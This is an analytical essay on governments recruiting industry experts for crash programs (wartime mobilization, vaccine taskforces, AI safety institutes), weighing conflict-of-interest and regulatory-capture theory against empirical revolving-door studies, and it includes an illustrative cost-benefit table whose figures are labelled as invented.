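# Relying on the regulated industry for expertise in crash state programs

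## Why governments in a hurry borrow staff from the firms they deal with

A crash program is a state effort to build in months a capability that would normally take years, with the money and legal powers that requires. Governments have run such programs to arm for war, to obtain vaccines in a pandemic and, since 2023, to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for dangerous abilities. Each time, many of the people who understood the work best were employed by companies that the state was about to buy from, direct or oversee, and governments recruited some of them. In the United States the practice goes back at least to 1917. Its defenders hold that a government in a hurry cannot find enough competent staff elsewhere. Its critics answer that these recruits carry their firms' interests into office, and that a state which relies on them may lose the ability to act against the firms at all.

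### Why the state runs short of people

Much of the knowledge a crash program needs comes from doing the job rather than from textbooks. Examples include how long a car plant takes to switch to aircraft engines and which contractor has a spare line for filling vaccine vials. In a new industry, only a handful of firms do the job. A ministry that wanted its own specialists would have to hire beginners and wait years while they learned, probably at those same firms.

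Pay narrows the field further. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff below the senior leaders at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A pay ceiling limits the pool to people who can afford the cut and care enough about the work to take it.

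Hiring procedures also cause delay. In December 2025 the US government announced the Tech Force, a plan to place about 1,000 early-career engineers in federal agencies for two years, guided by roughly 100 experienced managers from technology companies. The program offered salaries of $150,000 to $200,000 and drew more than 10,000 applications, according to Jacobs in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech*. Yet in May 2026 it had made about 200 hires and had around ten people at work, FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reported. The number at work reached about 60 in June. That month the Department of Energy's chief information officer complained that her personnel office could need a month to complete the paperwork for new arrivals, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*.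 The number was about 500 by mid-November, half the original target after eleven months, according to Robles (2026) in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. When a company lends an executive and keeps paying him, the government does not have to compete on salary and he does not have to choose between two careers.

Governments cause some staff shortages themselves. Nearly 20,000 federal IT workers had left under the Trump administration by June 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026), many of them during a campaign of layoffs and paid departures across the civil service. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), "Why are we replacing a workforce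 we already had" with people who may still answer to an outside employer? Her objection is weaker where the government never had such a workforce, as with testing the newest AI models in 2023. Even there, the British institute recruited from universities and the intelligence agencies as well as from industry.

### Three ways of borrowing people

In the oldest arrangement, the company keeps paying the people it lends to the government. Harlow, in *Dollar-a-Year Man*, describes the merchants, manufacturers and bankers who entered government service in 1917, in departments that matched their expertise, for a token dollar a year plus expenses. Macmillan's *Government by Commission* notes that those who served on the War Industries Board, the main American mobilization agency of the First World War, remained on their companies' payrolls. This is the defining feature of a dollar-a-year man. Officials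 used the same arrangement in the Second World War. Time reported that Donald Nelson, who ran war production from 1942, considered men "still drawing industry's thousands" essential to his agency. Later American officials replaced the dollar with the label "without compensation", or WOC.

Executives who joined the government could leave their company's payroll or stay on it, and both kinds could do the same work in the same office. Edward Stettinius gave up a $100,000 post as chairman of United States Steel in 1940 to run the raw materials section of President Roosevelt's defense commission, while businessmen around him served for a dollar, according to Time.

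American law restricts company pay for government officials but does not ban it entirely. The federal ban on outside pay for government work, now section 209 of the criminal code, descends from a proviso of 3 March 1917, according to the statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. A month later the country entered the war and filled its agencies with dollar-a-year men. The present ban exempts officials who take no government salary, so the old arrangement remains legal. In the 1980s government lawyers reviewed an exchange program under which companies would nominate employees for one-year terms in government and pay them throughout. A loosely related arrangement appeared recently in the Army Reserve, where Detachment 201 has commissioned technology executives. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*, reported that ethics watchdogs want answers about it.

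A secondee, by contrast, is on loan for a fixed time, and both sides expect the secondee to go back. The managers whom companies nominate for the Tech Force are secondees who take unpaid leave for one or two years and draw a government salary. The difficulty was that technology firms pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in installments as long as the employee stays with the firm. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, argued as head of the federal personnel office that nearly anyone worth recruiting would hold such awards and that asking people to forfeit them would be unworkable.

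Justice Department lawyers agreed in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that secondees could keep company shares that vested while they worked for the government. They reasoned that an employee who received an award in December 2024 and left for government in January 2026 had earned it through past work, so the shares that vested during his absence were not pay for government service. One of their conditions was that a firm should make any discretionary award before it decides whom to nominate, since a later award could be a disguised reward. At the personnel office's request, they also assumed that each secondee would stay out of any matter affecting his company and would work on discrete technical projects, away from policymaking.

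That answers the legal question about pay, but the secondee still has a financial stake in the company. The shares vest only if the secondee is still the company's employee, and their value rises and falls with the company's. The opinion cites a court's remark that such awards align employees' incentives with those of the firm. Whether this matters depends on the secondee's actual work, and the lawyers wrote their opinion before the program existed.

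An industry alumnus is someone who left the firm before joining government, though he may still own its shares. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind, one of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models), in December 2023 and started as a research director at the British institute the following April. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he admits that he had supposed, with his "AI lab blinders on", that most worthwhile safety research belonged inside the companies, a view he came to think was wrong. This is one man's recollection, and he is fond of the institute, but it suggests that people bring their old employer's view of the subject with them, which no rule about shares will prevent, though an alumnus at least has the chance to lose it.

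"Revolving door" is the common name for the movement of staff between government and industry, in both directions. The Tech Force provides for the move into industry, since its partner companies are to open paths to private jobs for its engineers when their terms end.

### Conflict, capture and dependence

A conflict of interest is a private stake that could sway an official's judgment. An official who owns shares in AI companies and advises the government on adopting AI has one, even if his advice is excellent. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that when he worked there such an arrangement "would have been a no-go".

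The usual remedies for a conflict of interest are recusal, which means staying out of decisions in which the official has a stake, and divestment, which means selling the stake. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became the first chair of the British AI institute, did both. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he agreed to sell his holding in the AI company Anthropic at its value on the date of his appointment in June 2023, so that he would gain nothing from later events. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions about companies in which he still had an interest. Divestment is the cleaner remedy but can be very expensive for the official. Recusal is easier for the official, but the state loses his advice on the firm he knows best. If one or two firms dominate a field, an expert recused from all decisions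 about them may have little left to do.

American law also allows waivers of conflict-of-interest rules for members of advisory committees. The statute, which the CDC reproduces, lets the appointing official certify in writing that the need for someone's services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest". The dispute over borrowed expertise is about how to weigh that need against the potential conflict, and the law leaves the judgment to the official who wants to make the appointment.

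Regulatory capture occurs when a public body serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. A mine inspectorate would be captured, for example, if it agreed the dates of its visits with the mine owners and let their engineers draft its safety rules. This could happen even if no inspector owned mining shares, and an inspector who did own shares might still be strict with the owners. Capture is therefore distinct from conflict of interest, which concerns a person rather than an institution, and theorists differ on how far one leads to the other. Pressure can also come from above. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), staff at the American counterpart of the British institute now report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that this could mute their findings in deference to the technology industry.

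Dependence is a separate problem, in which a public body cannot do its job without people, access or information that the firms can withhold. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic released a model named Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. Hogarth's sale of his shares did not help with this. The institute's director said that no organization outside the United States had received the model. Ministers announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any such outcome would last.

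### Buyer, allocator, overseer

The harm that an official with a conflict of interest can do depends on the state's role in dealing with the firm. When the state is a buyer, it needs to know who can deliver and at what price, and a biased official can steer a contract or overpay. When it allocates scarce steel or copper, it decides which factories run, so a biased official has power over his company's competitors as well as its own orders. When it oversees a firm, it judges the firm's products or conduct on the public's behalf, and a biased official can give a lenient verdict or skip a test. A single agency can play more than one of these roles, though usually one is the main one.

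The American wartime boards mainly allocated materials and directed production. The War Industries Board, created in July 1917, grew out of a looser system in which "committees of the industries" worked with a government council that had only advisory powers, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Mobilization for World War I*. The War Production Board took over the same task in January 1942, after several short-lived predecessors. By the autumn of 1943 it had refined its methods for allocating scarce materials and guiding the flow of components to factories, according to the official history in ibiblio's *Allocating Labor Supply*, while the Army and Navy went on placing their own contracts. The term "regulated industry" applies in a strong sense here, because executives held office in agencies that could tell their own companies what to make.

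There is plenty of evidence on the wartime case, but much of it comes from people with a side to defend, in official histories, congressional investigations and memoirs. Cuff (1967), in *A “Dollar-a-Year Man” in Government*, observed that writers on the First World War had mostly argued over how patriotic the businessmen were. Some, such as Grosvenor Clarkson, who wrote the standard account of the War Industries Board, praised them. Rose Stein, writing in 1936 after a Senate inquiry into the munitions trade, was scathing. Cuff accepted that the men were patriotic and asked what they thought patriotism required of them. That question is more useful, because a man can sincerely believe that what suits his industry is also what the war effort needs.

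The vaccine taskforces were buyers, set up to secure doses and the factories to make them before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce and the American Operation Warp Speed both began in the spring of 2020, and the European Union set up a joint negotiating team that summer. Separate medicines regulators decided whether the vaccines were safe, so although the pharmaceutical industry was regulated, its regulators were not the bodies that had borrowed its staff. The suspicion to test is therefore that the taskforces favored some firms or overpaid them, and audits, sworn testimony, contracts and ethics complaints are suitable evidence.

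AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, are weak overseers. The British one began in June 2023 as a taskforce, was renamed the AI Safety Institute that November and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that it has no regulatory power, that it does not approve or ban models, and that its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. The American body, part of the Commerce Department and also renamed since its founding, likewise relies on what companies choose to share. Calling the labs a regulated industry is a stretch in this case. If the labs captured an institute, the effect would appear in what it chose to test or publish, since it has no license to grant.

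Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, argues that the British institute "lacks commercial conflicts of interest". That is true of the institute itself, which sells nothing, but its staff include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each of them has to be checked for conflicts. The evidence for checking them is newer and sparser than in the other two cases, and consists largely of staff biographies, declarations of interests, the institutes' own test reports, and what the labs and governments have disclosed about the terms of access.

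## Theory: when borrowed expertise is worth its price

Most economic theory about capture concerns a permanent commission that sets a railroad's rates or a utility's prices. It needs some adapting to fit a taskforce that expects to close within two years and borrows some of its staff. It is still the best guide to how a firm's interests get into official decisions, and several of the ways involve no dishonesty.

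### Why a small industry beats a large public

The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something that industries buy. Only the state can coerce, and he listed four uses of that power that benefit an industry: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter makers want margarine suppressed) and enforced prices. Industries often prefer other favors to cash, because cash would attract new firms to share it. By his figures, American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much.

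Voters put up with this, Stigler argued, because elections are rare and cover every issue at once. A motorist who loses a few dollars a year to the quotas has no reason to study them and no way to vote on them separately, while a refiner's profit for the year may depend on them. A politician who refuses favors to ten industries gains ten organized opponents and no comparable bloc of grateful voters. Industries give parties votes and resources, and Stigler counted contributed services among the resources, such as a businessman heading a fund-raising committee. The work of an executive on loan is also a contributed service, though the administration receives it rather than the party.

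Stigler's evidence was weaker than his prose suggests. He found that in the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, and where railroads ran longer hauls and so competed less with trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation, that thinly populated states would have both long rail hauls and emptier roads, on which heavy trucks did less harm. They add that the deregulation of American airlines and trucking, within about a decade of Stigler's article, is hard to reconcile with his theory that industries use regulation to keep rivals out.

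Stigler's remedy applies to borrowed staff better than his statistics do. He thought it useless to preach to commissioners who favored the railroads. The way to get different commissioners was to change their political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". A dollar-a-year man breaks that rule by design, since his company pays his whole salary. Stigler's theory is less useful for predicting which firm gains when one company in an industry lends an executive. In his data, the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because political influence did not follow size as closely as market power did.

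### What an official can hide

Stigler barely distinguished legislators from the officials who work under them. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; journal version 1991) focuses on that relationship. Its model includes a monopoly firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which pays both. The model assumes that Congress wants what is best for the public, which Laffont and Tirole acknowledge is a simplification.

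At the outset, only the firm knows whether its costs are low or high. It can also work to lower them, but outsiders can't observe this effort. If Congress stays ignorant, a low-cost firm can pretend to be a high-cost one, collect a generous payment and put in little effort. Economists call the resulting gain a rent. The agency investigates, and with some probability it finds proof of the firm's true costs; otherwise it finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, so if it finds any, it can only report it or claim to have found nothing.

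The agency therefore can sell only its silence, and the firm will buy it only when the agency has found that costs are low. The firm would give up to its whole rent for that silence. But paying an official is wasteful, because bribes are risky and a favor or a promised job is usually worth less to the official than it costs the firm. Suppose that a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ measures the waste. A firm with a rent of R can then offer the agency a benefit worth at most R / (1 + λ), and Congress can block the deal by paying the agency that much extra when it reports low costs. With a hypothetical rent of $30 million and a λ of 0.5, the reward has to be $20 million.

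Such rewards are expensive, so Congress also reduces the rent by giving a firm that claims high costs a weaker incentive to economize. The firm's contract is closer to cost-plus, under which the state repays whatever the firm spends. No bribe takes place in the basic version of this model, so an investigator who looked only for corrupt payments would find nothing. The public still pays for the threat of capture through weaker cost incentives and bonuses for candor.

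Laffont and Tirole also found that the agency can only hide information, so an interest group gains from influencing it only if the group benefits from keeping Congress uninformed. Consumers who want the information disclosed do not. If there are only two types of firm, the problem disappears when Congress can shut down the high-cost firm, since a low-cost firm then gains nothing by pretending to have high costs. A government in a crash program can seldom do that, because it needs the steel or the vaccine and has few other suppliers.

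Their main remedy is for Congress to encourage candor by raising or lowering the agency's income. This is even harder to apply to a company employee who serves in government without compensation. Such an official has no government income to adjust, so the state has to rely on honors, embarrassment and the criminal law.

### When the prospect of a job helps

Laffont and Tirole list future employment among the ways to influence an official. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who thought an officer too strict with contractors "might be damaging his opportunity for a second career".

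Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, showed that an official's hope for an industry job can work in the government's favor. That hope gives her a reason to learn the industry, which may make her better at regulating it. She may also regulate more aggressively, because finding what a firm has hidden shows the firm how much she knows. Che extended the argument to collusion. An official who hopes to be paid for her silence must first find something the firm wants hidden, so she searches harder. Some of these deals fall through, and the government then gets the information.

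This argument is reassuring about officials who have yet to acquire expertise and could later work for several firms, such as the early-career engineers of the Tech Force. It offers little reassurance about a steel executive lent to a war board. He learned the industry years ago, and being strict with his own company would not impress the one employer he plans to return to.

The prospect of an industry job can also encourage leniency, as in a model by De Chiara and Schwarz in which a firm deals with one regulator after another. Because hiring is public, each lenient regulator who gets a good post shows the next one that the firm honors an unspoken bargain. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a blanket ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than a rule based on the regulator's report, such as one that lets an official join a firm soon after a harsh report but makes him wait after a favorable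 one.

In *Regulatory Capture: A Review*, Ernesto Dal Bó (2006) found that theory gave conflicting predictions about the revolving door, with little evidence then available to settle the matter. Economists have since measured its effects more carefully. Dal Bó also distinguished a narrow meaning of capture, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that supervises it, from a broad one, which covers any influence of special interests on the state. Borrowed staff fall between the two because they work inside the agency, as in the narrow meaning, but the agency in a crash program is often a buyer with no regulatory duties.

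### Capture without a bargain

Many recruits want nothing from their old firm but may still carry its views. James Kwak, a law professor, described how this happens in his chapter on "cultural capture" in *Preventing regulatory capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss (2014). Writing about financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, he argued that officials lean toward the views of people they see as their own kind, look up to or know socially. He expected the effect to be strongest on complex questions where the evidence does not point clearly one way. Geoffrey Irving described something similar in himself when he mentioned his "AI lab blinders". The weakness of the idea is that an outsider can hardly tell an official who has absorbed an industry's outlook from one who has heard a good argument and accepted it.

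Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how an industry can capture an agency by overloading it with information, even without sympathy or social ties. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and courts can overturn a rule if they do not. Companies may submit as much as they like. A well-funded industry can send so many technical objections that the agency spends its time answering them, while public interest groups, which cannot afford to read the file, drop out.

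These two accounts lead to opposite conclusions about borrowing expertise from industry. If Kwak is right, a recruit from industry brings the bias with him and may spread it to colleagues who admire him. If the problem is the one Wagner describes, the recruit helps solve it. Someone who used to write a vaccine company's manufacturing reports knows which twenty pages matter, and without such a person, a government depends on the company to point them out.

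### Is AI especially prone to capture?

Thomas Metcalf argued in the journal AI & Society in 2025 that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, he reasons that powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and that the captured rules would then cause harms and injustices of their own. A firm that asks for strict safety rules looks responsible, and the rules may also keep out rivals who cannot afford to comply.

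The theories above give the claim some support. A handful of frontier labs have large stakes and little trouble organizing, as in Stigler's account. They also know far more about their models than any official does, and experts disagree about the dangers, which is where Kwak expected social influence to matter most. But aircraft manufacturing is also concentrated, technical and dangerous, so these features show that AI is prone to capture, not that it is more prone than other industries.

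The available count of cases doesn't settle it either. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and looked for them in 100 articles published around the EU's negotiations on its AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The 249 cases they found are good evidence that the industry tried to influence policy when influence was most valuable. But the researchers chose those moments for that reason, and they had no matching count for banks or drug companies.

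Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, grants that capture can arise "almost sociologically", through ordinary contact, and that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do. But he thinks the main threat comes from doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who have more to lose from AI than AI companies do and could use a single powerful regulator to hold it back. Large technology firms, he argues, have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. He proposes that the government license several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that opt in would get protection from some lawsuits.

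Ball's point about other lobbies is fair, since in Laffont and Tirole's model the pressures of rival groups can add up instead of canceling out. His remedy is less convincing on borrowed staff, because private certifiers would recruit from the same small pool of people, and developers who can choose their examiner have a reason to choose a lenient one. He sees that danger and proposes safeguards. He also concedes that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had hired able staff, so he does not count hiring among the failings particular to government.

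In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against creating any new regulator. He says that legislators who rush to control a new technology write rules that companies like Google will help to shape and that entrench the incumbents. He would rather have courts apply the existing law of fraud and injury to AI, as they did to earlier inventions. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and the state sets up a testing body to find the danger earlier. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, in which sincere reformers campaign for a ban and smugglers profit from it, and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. On that view, a recruit from a safety team could act in good faith and still serve the incumbents.

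These objections concern a regulator with power over the market. The present institutes issue no binding rules, so an incumbent has little to gain by using them to keep out competitors. That would change if a government made their tests a condition of sale. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) includes the sensible caution that regulation is not always worse than the problem it is meant to fix, despite overwhelming evidence that industries distort it.

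### The trade-off with invented numbers

A government that is thinking of borrowing staff can set the value of speed against three costs. Borrowing pays when:

months saved × value of a month > money misdirected + (probability of a suppressed hazard × its harm) + lasting cost of dependence

The figures here are invented for illustration and do not estimate any real program. Suppose borrowed experts bring a program forward by four months, each worth $500 million to the public, and an unreported hazard does $50 billion of harm. In one case, the state is buying a product that an independent regulator must still approve. In the other, the state is testing a product for danger, and nobody checks it afterward.

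| $ million | Buyer | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of four months saved | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Money misdirected | 300 | 20 |
| Suppressed hazard | 50 (0.1% chance) | 2,500 (5% chance) |
| Lasting cost of dependence | 150 | 400 |
| Total cost | 500 | 2,920 |
| Balance | +1,500 | −920 |

The buyer comes out well ahead, and would still gain if its borrowed officials wasted five times as much money. The overseer loses by borrowing, although it saves the same four months. Almost all of the difference comes from the risk of suppression. The harm is so large that each percentage point added to that risk costs $500 million. The overseer avoids a loss only if the chance of suppression is about 3.2 percent or less, and nobody can estimate such a probability to the nearest point.

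The calculation is biased against borrowing in one respect, because it counts every hazard the recruits miss but none that a government without them would miss. Suppose that beginners would overlook the hazard 6 percent of the time out of ignorance. Experts who miss it 5 percent of the time, whether through loyalty or error, are then the safer choice, and the overseer should borrow them after all. The best case for borrowing in an oversight body is that the experts' knowledge uncovers more hazards than their loyalty leads them to hide. On these figures, a critic has to show that borrowed staff would miss the hazard over three percentage points more often than beginners would.

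Borrowing experts can increase or reduce the state's later dependence on industry, and this effect is the hardest to estimate. If the borrowed experts train civil servants before they leave, the next program will need fewer of them. But the government may take their presence as a reason not to train anyone, and it will then have to borrow again on whatever terms the firms offer. Ministers in an emergency have little reason to think about this, because the consequences fall on their successors. An independent estimate of the months saved is also hard to get, because the people best able to say how long the work would take without industry's help usually work in the industry.

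### What a crash program changes

Several of these models depend on repeated dealings. The unspoken bargain in De Chiara and Schwarz's model requires a succession of regulators who can see how the firm treated the last one. A taskforce that dissolves after a single program gives the firm little chance to build that reputation, so capture through job offers should be rarer. The taskforce's short life makes no difference to a secondee, who already has a job at the firm.

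Short programs also lose some benefits of repeated dealings between regulators and firms. *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995) finds that revolving doors can improve how regulated firms perform, provided that terms of office overlap and each side can respond to what the other did before. When managers and regulators serve fixed terms that begin and end together, firms in the model have hardly any incentive to invest. Crash programs come close to this, because everyone arrives at once and leaves when the emergency ends. Governments can avoid the problem by paying for factories in advance, but then the public bears the risk that the money goes to the wrong firm.

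Laffont and Tirole also assume stable rules. In their model, Congress knows the range of possible costs and the odds of each, so it can fix the agency's rewards before it receives any report. Nobody knows those odds for a vaccine that has not been made yet or an AI model with unfamiliar abilities.

Finally, the models allow time to learn. Che's official improves on the job over years, and a legislature that deals with an agency for long enough can compare its past reports with what later happened. A crash program has no time for either, so it recruits people for what they already know, and the government often acts on their advice before there has been a good test of it.

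## Statistical studies of officials who move between government and industry

Economists have tested whether officials who hope for an industry job treat firms leniently or work harder to impress them. Most of these studies follow people who leave government, since records show where they went and what they decided in office. Fewer studies, with less certain results, cover people who come from industry, as many recruits to a crash program do.

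### Evidence of favoritism

The clearest case comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that some of those examiners later joined. Nearly all of these were law firms, which file applications for inventors and pay considerably more than the government. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in a grant rate that averaged 63 percent.

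That gap alone does not prove favoritism. An examiner who grants most of a law firm's applications and then goes to work there might be generous to everybody, or the firm might write unusually good applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore compared such an examiner's decisions on her future employer's applications with her decisions on everyone else's, while allowing for how often that firm succeeded with other examiners. The gap narrowed to about 8.5 points. The examiner also could not have picked out the firm's easiest cases, because the office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit.

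An examiner might still have approved a firm's applications because she admired its work, and later applied for a job there for the same reason. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other law firms in the same ZIP code as the new employer, which could have hired the examiner but never did. Examiners' grant rates for these firms were also about 5 percentage points higher. Examiners favored their future employers by an average of 7.4 points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in strong years, though there is no obvious reason for a law firm's work to look better in a boom. Examiners who later left government also favored firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to find jobs, while those who stayed did not.

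The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents. If the favored firms had simply submitted better inventions, their patents should have been cited more often. Each of these patterns might have an innocent explanation, but it is hard to think of one that explains them all.

Even so, Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend banning such jobs. Patents from examiners who later left drew roughly 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents, so those who left may be better at the work, and a ban might stop people like them from becoming examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann also do not claim that anyone made a deal. An examiner who expects to ask a lawyer for a job may prefer not to annoy the lawyer.

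*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) cites other findings of leniency. Between 2000 and 2018, 38 percent of American insurance commissioners went to work in the insurance industry after their terms. Tenekedjieva (2020) found that they had been lenient in financial oversight before they left, and that oversight was stricter under laws that restricted such moves. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022) found that agency employees who later took private jobs had issued fewer rules than colleagues who stayed, and that their rules cost less to comply with. This last result is weaker evidence of favoritism, because people who dislike regulation may write fewer rules and also be more likely to leave.

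### Evidence of expertise or tougher enforcement

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, loses many lawyers to private firms, some of which defend companies against it. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) asked whether the prospect of those jobs made SEC lawyers more aggressive or more lenient.

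A study of the revolving door covered 336 SEC lawyers and 284 enforcement actions from 1990 to 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, and an early version of the study found no evidence that this had weakened enforcement, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive in naming chief executives as defendants or referring cases to the Justice Department, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). This greater aggressiveness fits Che's model.

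Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, cited an academic study of this kind to defend the revolving door, and he later joined a large law firm. The watchdog group POGO replied in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that such quantitative methods may miss subtle effects. The objection has some merit, because the data contain only actions that the SEC brought and would omit any case that a lawyer quietly dropped. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, also examined how deHaan and his co-authors had measured lawyers' incentives and the strength of oversight, since their result depends on both measures.

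Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the SEC result concerns how harsh a lawyer was in general and does not show whether he spared a particular defendant. An official could be strict with most firms and lenient with the one he hopes to join. Emery and Faccio report that Kempf (2020) found something like this outside government, among 245 credit analysts at the rating agency Moody's. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been lenient toward a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. The patent and SEC findings therefore need not contradict each other.

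Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. The risk may be greater among more senior officials. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) cites an argument that the movement of the SEC's division heads may expose the agency to cultural bias, similar to what Kwak described among financial regulators. The post also supports the simplest explanation of the mixed results, that the revolving door works differently in different agencies.

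The evidence on bank supervisors concerns their careers rather than their decisions. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former employees of the federal and state agencies that supervise American banks. They found that more people both joined and left these agencies when enforcement was intense. If banks were hiring supervisors as a reward for leniency, departures should not rise with enforcement. They prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks want people who learned the rules from the inside, and want them most when enforcement is strictest.

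The schooling explanation still raises a concern, because officials who can sell their knowledge of complicated rules have a reason to keep those rules complicated. The study also does not link any supervisor's decisions to the bank that later hired him, so it can reject a general pattern of trading leniency for jobs but cannot rule out individual cases. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 percent of the people who began in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who began in 2008. The best educated left soonest. Governments therefore had trouble keeping expert staff well before any emergency required them to borrow experts from industry.

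### Evidence that fits both explanations

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied American financial firms from 2001 to 2015 and found that a firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent on the day it announced the hiring of a former regulator, after allowing for movements in the industry. The average gain was 0.8 percent when the person joined the board or became one of the three most senior executives. Investors evidently thought these people valuable, but the gains do not show whether they expected better management or friendlier treatment from the regulator.

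Shive and Forster also found evidence that firms hire former regulators for their expertise. In the quarter after the hire, measures of the firm's risk fell and its risk management increased, especially if the recruit came from an agency that supervises financial risk directly. A firm that had hired a former regulator to help it evade the rules would more likely have taken greater risks. But the firm may have already decided to be more careful and hired the regulator as part of that plan, in which case the hire did not cause the change.

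Emery and Faccio studied government contracts by tracing the careers of 420,153 senior corporate figures at 12,869 American firms between 2000 and 2018. They found that more than half of the firms had at least one who had worked in a federal executive agency. They then looked at when the contracts came. A firm should gain before hiring an official if she had favored it in return for a job, but only afterward if it wanted her knowledge. Their example of such favoritism is Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official who went to prison for inflating the price of a deal to lease aircraft from Boeing, her future employer.

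In a typical year, a firm had about a 2.75 percent chance of winning a contract from any one of the relevant agencies. The year after the firm hired someone who had left that agency within the previous two years, its chance was about 2.2 percentage points higher, an increase of about 82 percent. Firms saw no such gain after hiring people who had left longer ago, typically 14 years earlier. Firms were also more likely to win contracts in the year before the appointment, as would be expected if officials had done favors in return for jobs. But this earlier gain was not statistically significant when Emery and Faccio compared the firms with similar ones that had hired no recent official. They also found no such gain before firms hired presidential appointees, who had the most power to grant favors.

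Emery and Faccio concluded that knowledge was the main explanation, but the public still paid more. Firms with a recent former official were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract at a higher price, and their increases were 24 percent larger. Harder projects do not explain the effect, which was concentrated in simpler contracts. Their summary in ProMarket, *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), stressed both the absence of systematic corrupt exchanges and the higher cost.

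The study's definition of knowledge includes personal connections at the agency as well as technical skill. The timing test can therefore separate a reward for past favors from a benefit that comes later, but it cannot show whether that later benefit comes from an engineer who writes better bids or a former colleague whose calls the agency answers.

### People who come from industry

*The Value of Revolving Doors in Public Procurement* (Barbosa and Straub, 2015) is the most relevant study for crash programs because it covers moves in both directions. In a version revised in 2020, Barbosa and Straub matched 2.3 million purchases of medicines, medical supplies and hospital equipment by Brazilian public bodies between 2000 and 2009 with employment records. The same hospitals bought these standard products repeatedly, so they could follow a hospital and a supplier over the years and see whether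 prices or quantities changed when someone moved from one to the other.

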